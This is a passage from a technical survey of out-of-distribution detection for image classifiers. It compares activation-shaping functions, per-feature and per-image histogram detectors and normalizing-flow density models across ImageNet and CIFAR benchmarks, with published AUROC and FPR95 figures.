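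PLF's flexibility can be a disadvantage when the tuning outliers are unrepresentative. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting*, applied PLF to a network that identifies radio transmitters from small imperfections in their hardware. They trained the network on three base stations in Salt Lake City and used a fourth as the outlier. When they tuned the detectors on the fourth station's signals from the second day and tested them on its signals from the first, PLF had an AUROC of 45.0%, worse than guessing. Capping, which has one parameter, reached 87.6%, and a three-parameter version of VRA reached 86.6%. With the days swapped, PLF was the best of the three at 75.7%. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi attribute PLF's low score to overfitting, although the tuning and test outliers came from the same transmitter.

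## Leaving the outlier term out, and results across networks

A developer can delete the term that contains p_out instead of assuming a shape for p_out. *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) derives the best shaping function with outlier samples and then drops the outlier term. The resulting function, which later papers call FS-OPT, needs only ID data.

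### Contributions to the top class score

Unit i contributes w_i z_i to the highest class score, where z_i is the unit's activation and w_i is the weight that connects it to the top class. Zhao and colleagues ignore the constant that the network adds to this score and sort the contributions into bins by the size of z_i. They divide the range between the 0.1 and 99.9 percentiles of all ID activations into 100 bins of equal width. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the range is 0 to 3.88, so each bin is about 0.039 wide.

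Adding up the contributions in each bin turns a photograph into a list of 100 numbers. The average of these lists over ID data is a vector a, and the average over outliers is a vector b.

Although a is built like a histogram, it does not estimate p_in, because a bin's contribution depends on the number of activations in it, their size and the weights that multiply them. Two densities could be equal in a bin while a and b differ there, if the outliers' activations occur in units with smaller weights. Sampling error is hardly a concern, because all 2,048 units share the same 100 bins, and 1.28 million training images therefore supply about 2.6 billion activations.

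### The best weights with and without outliers

The shaping function multiplies every activation in bin k by a number θ_k. If shaping does not change which class comes top, the average top score becomes θ·a for ID data and θ·b for outliers, and the gap between them is θ·(a − b). (On ResNet-50 the top class changed for 6.8% of a sample of training images. Allowing for such changes moved FPR95 only from 41.84% to 41.81%.)

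To rule out simply scaling θ up, a problem that Xu and colleagues solved with a penalty, Zhao and colleagues fix its length at √K, where K is the number of bins. This is the length of a vector of ones, which would leave every activation unchanged. The gap is then largest when θ points in the same direction as a − b:

θ = √K (a − b) / ‖a − b‖.

Without the outlier term, the solution is

θ = √K a / ‖a‖.

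Here is an example with three bins:

| Activations | a | b | θ with outliers | θ without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −2 | −1 | −0.55 | −0.49 |
| Middle | 6 | 3 | 1.64 | 1.48 |
| High | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.74 |

Before shaping, the average top score is 7 for ID data and 5 for outliers, a gap of 2. The solution with outliers widens the gap to 5.48, and the one without them to 4.95.

Both solutions reverse the sign of low activations, whereas VRA sets them to zero. The reversal also occurs on ResNet-50, where activations below about 0.5 are often multiplied by negative weights. On average, these weights are more negative for ID data than for outliers, so reversing the sign raises the top score more for ID data. High activations are multiplied by larger weights in ID data but are more common in outliers. These two effects partly cancel, so θ falls.

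Unlike a density ratio, the formula uses the difference between a and b, so an empty bin does not produce an infinite value. However, the resulting function depends on where the bins are. Suppose two bins contribute 2 and 1 for ID data, which gives them weights in the ratio 2:1. If we split the first into two bins that contribute 1 each, all three weights become equal and the function is flat. Using bins of equal width removes this ambiguity for one scale, but bins of equal width in the squared activation would give a different function. As with g*, the widest gap does not necessarily give the best AUROC.

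### When the outlier term matters

Dropping b involves an assumption about outliers. The solutions with and without b are the same if b points in the same direction as a and is shorter, meaning that outliers contribute in the same proportions as ID data but less in total. Scoring by p_in alone instead assumes that outliers are evenly spread.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the assumption roughly holds because the part of b perpendicular to a should be small. If outliers resemble ID data, b should have nearly the same direction as a. If they look very different, their class scores should be low, which makes b short.

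Their published measurements allow a check. Let r be the length of b divided by the length of a, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. The angle φ between the two solutions then satisfies

cos φ = (1 − rc) / √(1 + r² − 2rc).

The solution without outliers achieves a fraction cos φ of the largest possible gap. The table gives the angles for eight outlier sets on ResNet-50, along with the AUROC of each solution. Species contains photographs of living species, OpenImage-O contains varied photographs and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

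| Outlier set | r | c | Angle φ | AUROC without outliers | AUROC with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.59 | 0.99 | 11° | 90.15% | 90.06% |
| iNaturalist | 0.48 | 0.97 | 12° | 96.63% | 96.53% |
| SUN | 0.55 | 0.98 | 13° | 92.84% | 92.90% |
| OpenImage-O | 0.56 | 0.98 | 14° | 92.54% | 92.31% |
| Textures | 0.51 | 0.96 | 16° | 95.48% | 95.82% |
| MNIST | 0.42 | 0.84 | 19° | 99.34% | 99.32% |
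| Species | 0.72 | 0.99 | 19° | 78.59% | 78.69% |
| ImageNet-O | 0.91 | 0.99 | about 50° | 59.33% | 70.19% |

For iNaturalist, the solution without outliers achieves 98% of the largest gap. For ImageNet-O it achieves only about 60%. (Rounding in the published figures allows an angle anywhere from 42° to 58°.)

If a has length 1, the part of b perpendicular to a has a length of only 0.12 for iNaturalist and 0.13 for ImageNet-O. But subtracting b also removes most of a when the two vectors are nearly equal. The part of a − b along a has length 0.53 for iNaturalist and only 0.10 for ImageNet-O, which is less than the perpendicular part. The argument for dropping b therefore fails for outliers that produce almost the same contributions as ID data. These outliers are also among the hardest to detect. ImageNet-O's images were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them with high confidence, and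 the plain energy score does worse than chance at detecting them, with an AUROC of 41.92%.

On the other seven sets, knowing b changed AUROC by at most 0.34 points, and the solution without outliers was slightly better on four of them. On ImageNet-O, knowing b raised AUROC by 11 points, but b came from ImageNet-O itself. When Zhao and colleagues computed the weights with iNaturalist as the outliers, AUROC on ImageNet-O was 60.01%, hardly better than without outliers.

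### How many bins the function needs

Most of FS-OPT's improvement over the energy score on ResNet-50 comes with ten bins or fewer, and even a single bin gives a large gain. With one bin, θ is 1 between the limits, so the only effect is to set activations outside them to zero. Since the lower limit on this network is 0, only the highest 0.1% of activations are zeroed.

The exact upper limit matters little unless it is low enough to affect common activations. With 100 bins, lowering it from the 99.9th percentile to the 99th changed FPR95 from 41.82% to 41.00%, but lowering it to the 90th raised FPR95 to 57.45%. A function this simple gains little from a fine-grained histogram of either density, so better bin-width rules would probably not improve it much.

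### From one network to another

VRA's two cutoffs approximate a function that Xu and colleagues found in histograms from a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-101. Zhao and colleagues tested VRA and FS-OPT on eight ImageNet networks, including MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolutions nor attention, and the vision transformers ViT and Swin. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports results for its piecewise linear function, PLF, on four of these networks. The table shows AUROC averaged over the eight outlier sets above, with the energy-score version of FS-OPT.

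| Network | Energy | Capping | VRA | FS-OPT | PLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.01% | 86.54% | 88.58% | 88.56% | 89.36% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 82.83% | 85.37% | 86.83% | 86.62% | 87.49% |
| ViT-B-16 | 67.65% | 76.86% | 35.66% | 82.66% | 81.06% |
| ViT-L-16 | 70.11% | 81.07% | 16.70% | 82.94% | 83.92% |
| Swin-S | 75.95% | 85.10% | 20.34% | 84.99% | – |
| Swin-B | 60.14% | 80.10% | 17.64% | 84.21% | – |
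| MLP-Mixer-B | 78.42% | 77.18% | 18.73% | 75.94% | – |
| MLP-Mixer-L | 79.01% | 78.32% | 21.23% | 78.11% | – |

VRA and FS-OPT perform almost equally well on ResNet-50, but VRA does very poorly on every transformer and MLP-Mixer. Its 16.70% on ViT-L-16 is far worse than guessing. Reversing the ranking would give 83.30%, about as good as FS-OPT, so the shaped scores still separate the two groups but rank them in the wrong order. A developer without outliers could not tell that the order was wrong.

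Zhao and colleagues used the same cutoffs, 0.5 and 1.0, on all eight ImageNet networks, so their test can't show that the density shape behind VRA is absent in transformers. Transformers produce negative as well as positive activations in this layer, and with these settings VRA sets every activation below 0.5 to zero, including all the negative ones.

For the CIFAR datasets, the cutoffs were instead the 60th and 95th percentiles of the training activations. On a ViT-B-16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, VRA had an AUROC of 96.86%, compared with 97.22% for the energy score. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 88.49% and 88.82%. This suggests that copying the cutoffs caused much of VRA's earlier poor performance, although the ID data also differed. Even with percentile cutoffs, VRA can do much worse than the energy score. On a small MLP-Mixer trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 65.95%, compared with 82.84%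 for the energy score.

FS-OPT recomputes *a* from each network's ID data. The procedure stays the same, but the shape can change between networks, which probably explains why FS-OPT stays above 82% on both ViT models. Still, it did worse than the plain energy score on both MLP-Mixers in the table. Its AUROC averaged 87.70% over three networks trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.19% for the energy score. Zhao and colleagues conclude that shaping seems ineffective on smaller data sets such as CIFAR-10.

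*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives more direct evidence about the densities. It sorts each input's activations by size and compares the average sorted list for outliers with the one for ID data. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the largest activations were larger for outliers than for ID data, in line with Sun and colleagues' reason for capping. They were smaller for outliers on a ResNet-18 trained on a 200-class subset of ImageNet and tested with the same five outlier collections.

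The number of ID classes also differs between these two tests, but ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern as the ResNet-18 trained on the ImageNet subset. The paper infers that the pattern depends more on the model than on the data. If so, a developer can't measure p_out on one network and reuse it on another, even when the outlier photographs are the same. Capping helped less on the ImageNet-subset ResNet-18, where AUROC rose from 87.51% to 88.13%, than on the ResNet-50, where it rose from 84.03% to 87.15%.

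A simple shape can still work on other networks if its settings are adapted. With the cap tuned for each network, capping raised AUROC from 72.35% to 79.12% on ViT-B/16 and from 59.36% to 80.85% on ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network that also has negative activations in its penultimate layer. Tuning did not make every method work well, and one version of ASH scored only 22.68% and 26.86% on the same two networks. The tuning used held-out outliers, so these results show what is possible with some knowledge of p_out.

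### Near and far outliers

OpenOOD divides its test outliers into near sets, whose classes resemble the ID classes, and far sets, whose classes are less similar. Mondal and colleagues used it to compare shaping functions with nearest neighbours, a detector that measures the distance from an input's activations to those of its k-th closest training example. A short distance indicates a high p_in, so the detector in effect scores inputs by an estimate of the joint ID density, with no outlier term. The table gives AUROC on near, then far outliers, using a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for the other datasets.

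| ID data | Energy | Capping | VRA | PLF | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.6 / 91.2 | 87.1 / 90.4 | 87.1 / 90.4 | 89.5 / 92.4 | 90.6 / 93.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 80.8 / 80.5 | 80.2 / 82.4 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 82.5 / 90.9 | 81.9 / 92.3 | 82.0 / 92.5 | 83.3 / 93.8 | 81.6 / 93.2 |
| ImageNet | 75.9 / 89.5 | 77.4 / 93.7 | 77.9 / 94.4 | 78.2 / 96.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |

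Shaping helps most with far outliers on ImageNet, where PLF beats the energy score by 6.8 points. On near outliers, capping and VRA are slightly worse than the energy score in three of the four tests, and PLF does not improve on it for CIFAR-100. Nearest neighbours is the best of the five methods on CIFAR-10 but the worst on near outliers for ImageNet, so replacing shaping with a joint density estimate does not always improve results.

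PLF has the best record of the shaping functions, but the comparison does not show how well it would do if tuned without outliers. Following OpenOOD's rules, Mondal and colleagues tuned PLF's seven parameters on 1,000 images from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR tests and on 1,763 images from OpenImage-O for the ImageNet tests. Both collections also supply test outliers. Capping and VRA have fewer parameters to tune on such samples. The comparison does not include FS-OPT.

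The averages for the energy score and capping on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet match those in *Ranked Activation Shift* to two decimal places, so the two papers' results for these methods should count as one set of measurements.

### Familiar classes in unfamiliar pictures

Mondal and colleagues also tested the detectors on covariate shifts, in which the classes are familiar but the pictures have changed. They kept the settings from the ImageNet test. Every changed picture counts as an outlier in the AUROC figures below.

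| Change | Energy | Capping | VRA | PLF | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions such as noise and blur | 82.5% | 82.3% | 82.8% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| Newly collected photographs | 58.6% | 58.5% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 56.4% |
| Drawings and other styles | 87.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 87.6% |
| Adversarial changes (AutoAttack) | 85.0% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 86.7% | 86.0% |
| Adversarial changes (PGD) | 57.5% | 59.2% | 59.5% | 62.1% | 64.9% |
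| Images from Stable Diffusion | 73.1% | 73.8% | 73.7% | 72.0% | 73.0% |
| Images from BigGAN | 42.4% | 38.9% | 40.2% | 54.0% | 37.9% |
| Photographs with several labels | 66.2% | 69.5% | 68.9% | 66.0% | 53.9% |
| Average | 69.0% | 69.1% | 69.3% | 71.2% | 68.1% |

On average, capping and VRA are within 0.3 points of the energy score. PLF gains 2.2 points, but two thirds of that gain comes from the BigGAN images, where it is still close to chance. Temperature scaling has the highest average of all 21 detectors, 71.7%. It divides the class scores by a constant before the softmax and does not shape activations.

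*COOkeD* defines outliers in a way that makes pictures of known classes ID data, so a high figure in this table would be undesirable. *Ranked Activation Shift* includes a test with the opposite labelling, which adds changed pictures of known classes to the ID data and keeps new classes as the outliers. On ImageNet, the energy score's AUROC drops from 84.03% to 66.67% and capping's from 87.15% to 73.64%. Capping still has the higher AUROC, but both detectors give many changed pictures scores similar to those of new classes.

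### The same architecture, trained differently

Recent comparisons often include several architectures. *TriScore* (2026), for example, tests its detector against 15 others on two convolutional networks and two transformers. But networks with the same architecture can also have different activations, because developers train them differently.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, isolated this effect by running 21 existing detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50s, with eight outlier sets. The networks were all trained on ImageNet but with different methods, including adversarial training, several kinds of data augmentation and newer recipes designed for high accuracy.

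SCALE had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21. But SCALE, ASH and capping all did best, or nearly best, on the ResNet-50 with the original training recipe, and their results varied widely on the other networks. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that such detectors have become specialised to the network researchers usually develop and test them on. Some newer recipes, including ones that blend training images, compress the activations and make them sparser, which increases the overlap between ID data and outliers.

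The type of outlier accounted for 34% of the variance in AUROC scores. The pairing of model and detector accounted for another 21%, far more than either the model or the detector alone. When Krumpl and colleagues left out near outliers, which all the detectors identify poorly, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

Krumpl and colleagues chose the percentiles for capping, ASH and SCALE separately for each network, using held-out ID data and outliers. Copied cutoffs therefore can't explain this variation, though they might explain VRA's collapse on transformers. A shaping function that suits one ResNet-50's activations may suit another's poorly, even if both were trained on the same photographs and the developer has outliers for tuning.

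## Tests of detectors that use only in-distribution histograms

Instead of shaping the activations and then relying on the energy score, a developer can use ID histograms as the detector itself, flagging inputs whose activations are rare in the training data. Each network gets its own histograms, so developers don't have to copy cutoffs from one architecture to another. The formulas contain no p_out, but researchers often use outliers to choose the settings.

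### One histogram per feature

Markus Goldstein and Andreas Dengel introduced the histogram-based outlier score, or HBOS, in 2012. They designed it for tables of data, where a feature is a column such as age or blood pressure, but it works equally well with activations. It builds one histogram per feature, finds the bin that each of an input's values falls in, and adds up the negative logarithms of the shares of samples in those bins:

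HBOS(x) = −Σ log(share of samples in the bin that contains x_i).

A high score suggests an outlier. (The original version scales each histogram so that its tallest bar has height 1. With bins of equal width, this subtracts the same constant from every score and leaves the ranking unchanged.)

The histogram of ten photographs had 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of them in its four bins. Suppose a second unit's histogram has 10%, 20%, 60% and 10%. A photograph that falls in the first unit's first bin and the second unit's third bin scores −log 0.4 − log 0.6 = 1.43. One that falls in the last bin for both units scores −log 0.1 − log 0.1 = 4.61.

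Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the shares, so these scores correspond to estimated probabilities of 24% and 1%. The estimates are correct if the features are independent. In that case, HBOS ranks inputs by p_in as precisely as the bin width allows, but this ranking is the best one only when outliers are evenly spread.

If the features are dependent, HBOS misses outliers that differ from ID data only in how their features vary together. It also counts the same evidence several times. Suppose ten units always rise and fall together, and all ten are in a rare bin for 10% of ID photographs. Each of those photographs gets 23.0 points for one mildly unusual property. An outlier with three independent units in bins that each hold 1% of ID data gets only 13.8 points for them, although just one ID photograph in a million has all three units in those bins.

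Goldstein and Dengel found HBOS as reliable as slower methods for global outliers, which have extreme values, but poor for local outliers, which look odd only when compared with their nearest neighbours. ADBench, a 2022 comparison of 30 anomaly detectors on 57 mostly tabular data sets, found that none of the unsupervised methods, which included HBOS, was statistically better than the others. So ignoring dependence between features is not a serious handicap on typical tabular data. But most of the benchmark's data sets have fewer than a hundred features, and the unsupervised methods learn from data that already contain some anomalies.

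### Layer histograms

Moody and Usevitch arrived at nearly the same score while solving a different problem. They work on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which have a learnable curve on each connection instead of a single weight. Each curve covers a limited interval, which has to move during training as the previous layer's outputs change.

The AdaptKAN network keeps a histogram of every input to every layer. After each batch of training data, it multiplies the old histogram by 1 − α and adds α times the new batch's histogram. Two extra bins count the values below and above the interval. The interval stretches if either extra bin holds more than the tallest ordinary bin, and shrinks if a bin at its edge is nearly empty. With α = 0.01, a single stray value adds 0.01 to its bin. After a hundred more batches, only 0.0037 remains, and if the last of those batches completes another pass through the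 training data, the default rule removes the bin.

These histograms can also be used to detect outliers. An input's score is the average, over all features, of the log of the share of in-distribution data in the bin that contains the input's value. This is HBOS with the sign reversed, divided by the number of features. A second version adds 0.1 times the log of the highest softmax probability.

For the published detection tests, Moody and Usevitch built the histograms from the features of ordinary ResNet-18s supplied by OpenOOD, without using AdaptKAN. They used 200 bins per feature for the first version and 50 for the second. The table gives AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

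| Outliers | Softmax confidence | Nearest neighbours | Histograms | Histograms and softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (near) | 78.47% | 77.02% | 63.62% | 70.96% |
| Tiny ImageNet (near) | 82.07% | 83.34% | 72.94% | 79.72% |
| Handwritten digits (far) | 76.09% | 82.36% | 97.45% | 94.88% |
| House numbers (far) | 78.42% | 84.15% | 96.89% | 96.15% |
| Textures (far) | 77.32% | 83.66% | 87.45% | 88.22% |
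| Places (far) | 79.23% | 79.43% | 64.73% | 73.38% |
| Average | 78.60% | 81.66% | 80.51% | 83.89% |

The combined version has the best average of the 17 methods that Moody and Usevitch compare, but only because of its results on the two sets of digits. On the other four sets it averages 78.07%, behind softmax confidence at 79.27% and nearest neighbours at 80.86%. The histograms alone average 72.19% on those four.

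Digits look so unlike the training photographs that many individual features probably take rare values. A photograph of a street or kitchen, however, has much the same edges, colours and textures as the training images, so each feature's value may be common on its own. Moody and Usevitch acknowledge that their histograms approximate only the marginals and so can't fully describe the ID distribution. They accept this because estimating only the marginals avoids the curse of dimensionality.

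With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, histograms alone average 93.06%, compared with 92.19% for nearest neighbours. Adding softmax confidence raises the average only to 93.17%. An earlier detector that compares trained and untrained Kolmogorov–Arnold networks reaches 94.12%, but it needs extra training and has to store far more numbers.

Moody and Usevitch also say it is unclear how to choose the range and number of bins for other architectures. AdaptKAN sets the range automatically, but a developer who adds histograms to an existing classifier has to choose both.

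### Neuron activation coverage

Software testers measure coverage, the share of a program that their tests have run, because the untested parts may contain bugs. In *Neuron Activation Coverage*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to single units in a neural network. They treat the network's answer as less reliable if a unit is in a state that it rarely entered on training data.

They define a unit's state using both its activation and its effect on the output. They measure the network's confidence by the KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the classes and the softmax probabilities. This divergence is zero when all classes have equal probability. They multiply the unit's activation by the derivative of the divergence with respect to that activation. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−αv)), then converts the product v into a state between 0 and 1.

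For example, a unit in the penultimate layer of the cat-and-dog network might have an activation of 2, a weight of 0.5 to "cat" and a weight of −0.5 to "dog". If the network gives "cat" 98%, its probabilities differ from the uniform 50% by 0.48 and −0.48. The rate of change is 0.5 × 0.48 + (−0.5) × (−0.48) = 0.48, so v is 2 × 0.48 = 0.96 and, with α = 1, the state is 0.72. If the network gives both classes 50%, both differences are zero and every unit has a state of 0.5, whatever its activation.

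A histogram of each unit's states on ID data gives a density κ, and the unit's coverage is

min(κ, r) / r,

where r is the density that counts as full coverage. The detector averages coverage over the units in a layer and adds up the layers. A low total suggests an outlier.

Suppose r is 1 and three units are in states with densities of 3, 0.5 and 0. Their coverages are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the average is 0.5. HBOS would give this input an infinite score because one bin is empty. With coverage, an empty bin can lower a layer's average by at most 1/N, where N is the number of units, so the score is much less sensitive to gaps in a small sample. But coverage ignores all differences in density above r. It roughly counts the units in familiar states, and does not rank inputs by p_in even when the units are independent.

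On OpenOOD's far outliers, coverage had an FPR95 of 18.31% for CIFAR-10 and 40.14% for CIFAR-100, compared with 24.27% and 50.74% for the next best methods. On ImageNet, its AUROC over three far sets averaged 95.29% with a ResNet-50 and 93.16% with a vision transformer. ASH was slightly better on the ResNet-50, at 95.74%, but fell to 51.55% on the transformer. This supports giving each network its own histograms.

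In Moody and Usevitch's comparison, coverage did worse than softmax confidence on near outliers for CIFAR-100, averaging 75.94% against 80.27%. It also did badly on Places, at 73.06%, but well on both sets of digits, at about 93%. The plain histograms had the same strengths and weaknesses.

Detection performance depends heavily on which values go into the histogram. With iNaturalist as the outliers and only the last of the ResNet-50's four stages in use, replacing raw activations with the states defined above lowered the FPR95 from 35.72% to 16.58%.

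The detector's performance also depends on its settings. On CIFAR-10, again with the last stage alone, FPR95 was 23.50% with 50 bins and 40.36% with 1,000. Liu and colleagues built these histograms from only 1,000 training images, so 1,000 bins leave an average of one image per bin. Changing r from 1 to 50 raised FPR95 to 36.70%, and changing α from 100 to 1,000 raised it to 92.69%, which makes the detector almost useless. They chose the settings on OpenOOD's validation data, which include sample outliers, so a developer without sample outliers might choose worse settings.

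### HAct

The histograms described so far pool many images for each feature. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2023), in *HAct*, instead build a histogram from a single image by pooling the connections in a layer. If x_j is the j-th input to the layer and W_ij is the weight that connects it to output i, they compute

A_ij = |W_ij x_j|

for every connection and record how the results are distributed. The final layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs, so one photograph supplies about two million values.

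For example, suppose a layer has inputs of 1, 0 and 2. The weights to its first output are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, and those to its second are −0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The six values of A are 0.5, 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 1.2. Many inputs to later layers are exactly zero, so HAct leaves out values below a cutoff ε, which here removes the two zeros. Bins from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.3 then hold 50%, 25% and 25% of the remaining values.

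Detection takes four steps:

1. For each class, compute an average histogram from the training images that the network assigns to it.
2. For a new image, find the class that the network predicts.
3. Measure the Wasserstein distance between the image's histogram and that class's average.
4. Flag the image if the distance exceeds a threshold τ.

In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance between two histograms is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. For example, turning 50%, 25% and 25% into 25%, 25% and 50% means moving 25% of the probability across two bins, so the distance is half a bin width. Comparing only the bar heights would give the same result however far apart the two changed bins were. The class average, called a Wasserstein barycentre, is the histogram with the smallest total distance to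 those of the training images.

Mondal and Sundaramoorthi combine layers by flagging an image if any layer flags it. Two layers that each accept 95% of ID images might together accept as few as 90%, so each layer's threshold has to be looser for the detector to accept 95% overall. A convolutional layer can have billions of connections, so in these layers they sample one in 32 input channels and one in 32 output channels. On a ResNet-50, the detector takes 90 milliseconds per image.

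HAct's histogram records how large the values are but not which connections produced them, so two images that activate completely different units can have the same histogram. HAct therefore doesn't estimate p_in over the activations.

| ID data and outliers | Network | Layers used | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet; four outlier sets | ResNet-50 | Final and one convolutional | 0.03% | 99.98% |
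| ImageNet; four outlier sets | MobileNet-v2 | Final and two convolutional | 0.08% | 99.98% |
| Handwritten digits; clothing | Small network | Final | 12.50% | 95.50% |
| Eight CIFAR-10 classes; the other two | Small network | Final | 82.25% | 67.12% |
| Eight CIFAR-10 classes; the other two | Small network | Final and one convolutional | 24–42% | 91–94% |

In the ImageNet tests, HAct accepted only 0.02% of the outliers on iNaturalist, SUN and Places. The best earlier method had an average FPR95 of 20.70% across all four outlier sets. Even Xu and colleagues' full histograms, which included the outliers under test, had an FPR95 of 3.50%. HAct could in principle do better than those histograms because it also uses a convolutional layer, but a gap this large needs an explanation.

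HAct did much worse on CIFAR-10. The network was trained on eight classes, and images of the other two, deer and ships, served as outliers. Using only the final layer, HAct accepted 82.25% of the outliers. This figure is not directly comparable to the 0.03% on ImageNet, which required two layers. Adding a convolutional layer reduced FPR95 to between 24% and 42%, depending on how many channels were sampled, but even 24% is 800 times the ImageNet figure.

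The small network may account for part of the difference. The image sources may also contribute, since the deer and ships come from the same collection as the ID images, while the ImageNet outliers come from other collections. Collections can differ in cropping, resizing and compression, and a detector might pick up these differences instead of unfamiliar content. The published results can't separate these explanations, but preparing all the files identically and testing on held-out ImageNet classes would help.

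Mondal and Sundaramoorthi tuned the cutoff ε for accuracy on the outliers in the benchmark's test sets. On the ResNet-50's convolutional layer, a cutoff of zero gives an FPR95 of 23.26%, while cutoffs of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 all give 0.03%. A developer could decide to leave out the zeros without seeing any outliers, so tuning explains little of the ResNet-50 result. Tuning matters more for MobileNet-v2, where FPR95 ranges from 0.08% to 28.61% depending on the cutoffs for the two convolutional layers. They also used the benchmark's outliers to choose the layers and sampling rate.

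The same two researchers, with two co-authors, left HAct out of the semantic-shift tables in their 2026 paper on PLF. Mondal and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 35.82% for PLF with a ResNet-50, over eight outlier sets that include HAct's four. If HAct's figures are right, its average would be lower than PLF's even if it accepted 71% of the outliers in the other four sets. The omission might just reflect the paper's focus on shaping functions, but the tables include several methods of other kinds. The omission is some reason for caution about the 0.03%, though it does not show that the figure is wrong.

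### Whether trained features contain the difference

All these detectors depend on features that a network learned for another purpose. Li and colleagues argue that this is a fundamental mistake, because training on ID classes may not teach a network what sets outliers apart. In one of their examples, a network's activations for dogs and cats overlap. A histogram of the network's features can't recover a difference that those features don't contain.

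To estimate how much information is missing, they trained a linear classifier to separate the penultimate activations of ID images from those of the test outliers, then scored it on held-out images of both kinds. They treat the gap between its AUROC and 100% as error that no detector using those features can avoid. The gap was more than 5 points on ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of new classes, even with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer trained on internet-scale data.

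Some of this error may be avoidable, because the features may contain information that a linear classifier can't use. Such a classifier would fail on the earlier example of two activations with opposite correlations, which a joint histogram separates perfectly.

Li and colleagues also found that existing detectors fail to use much of the available information. Keeping only the combinations of activations that best exposed the test outliers raised the AUROC of a standard distance-based detector by more than 10 points on average, but those outliers would not be available in deployment. HBOS and coverage probably have the same problem, because they weight every unit in a layer equally, including units that do not help detect outliers.

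A more accurate p_in does not necessarily improve detection either. Li and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each ImageNet class in the activations of a ResNet-50, then deliberately worsened the fit by replacing the measured covariances with simpler ones. Detection improved steadily as the fit got worse.

In one of their examples of this, ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and outliers follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector that uses the exact p_in flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 85.5%. A model that puts the ID mean far below zero fits the ID data very poorly, but it flags the highest values first, as the density ratio would, and has an AUROC of 92.1%.

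One reply to the objection about features is that larger networks trained on more varied data learn more features. Li and colleagues agree that this helps, but they found that the error on ImageNet-OOD fell very slowly with scale, and that the best of six existing detectors always did worse than the linear classifier.

Another reply is to combine features with class scores. Adding softmax confidence to a distance-based score improved detection for some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. The network computes its class scores from the same features, so the scores can't distinguish inputs that the features don't.

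A third proposal is to measure disagreement among several networks that all fit the training data. Li and colleagues argue that this disagreement shrinks as the amount of ID data grows, even though the outliers still differ from the ID data just as much.

Using earlier layers is the most promising reply, because their test covers only the penultimate layer. With CIFAR-100, coverage computed from the last stage of a ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 58.37% on far outliers, and adding the stage before it raised this to 85.25%. HAct's AUROC on the deer and ships rose from 67.12% to more than 90% when it also used a convolutional layer. Both classifiers were trained only on ID classes, but their earlier layers retained differences that their last layers had largely lost.

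## Tests of density models on whole inputs

A density model trained on whole images represents how the pixels vary together, which separate histograms miss. It also does not rely on features that a classifier learned for another purpose. If such a model estimated p_in accurately enough, a developer might hope to flag low-density inputs and ignore p_out.

### How a normalizing flow computes a density

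A normalizing flow is a neural network that converts an input x into a list of numbers z = f(x) of the same length, using only reversible steps. Training adjusts the network until ID inputs come out looking like samples from a standard normal distribution. The density of x then follows from the rule for changing coordinates:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|,

where p_Z is the standard normal density. The second term, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x.

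Determinants are slow to compute for thousands of pixel values, so many flows use coupling layers. A coupling layer leaves half of the values unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for each of the others. The volume term is the sum of the logarithms of the scales. For example, suppose x is (0.5, 1) and the layer computes a scale of 2 and a shift of −1 from the second value. Then z is (2 × 0.5 − 1, 1) = (0, 1), which has a standard normal density of 0.0965. The layer doubles lengths in one direction, so the density of x is twice that, or 0.193.

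### Higher densities for house numbers

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow built from coupling layers, on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. They then computed the likelihood of new images, which is the density the trained model assigns to them. The table shows the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

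| Training data | ID test images | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

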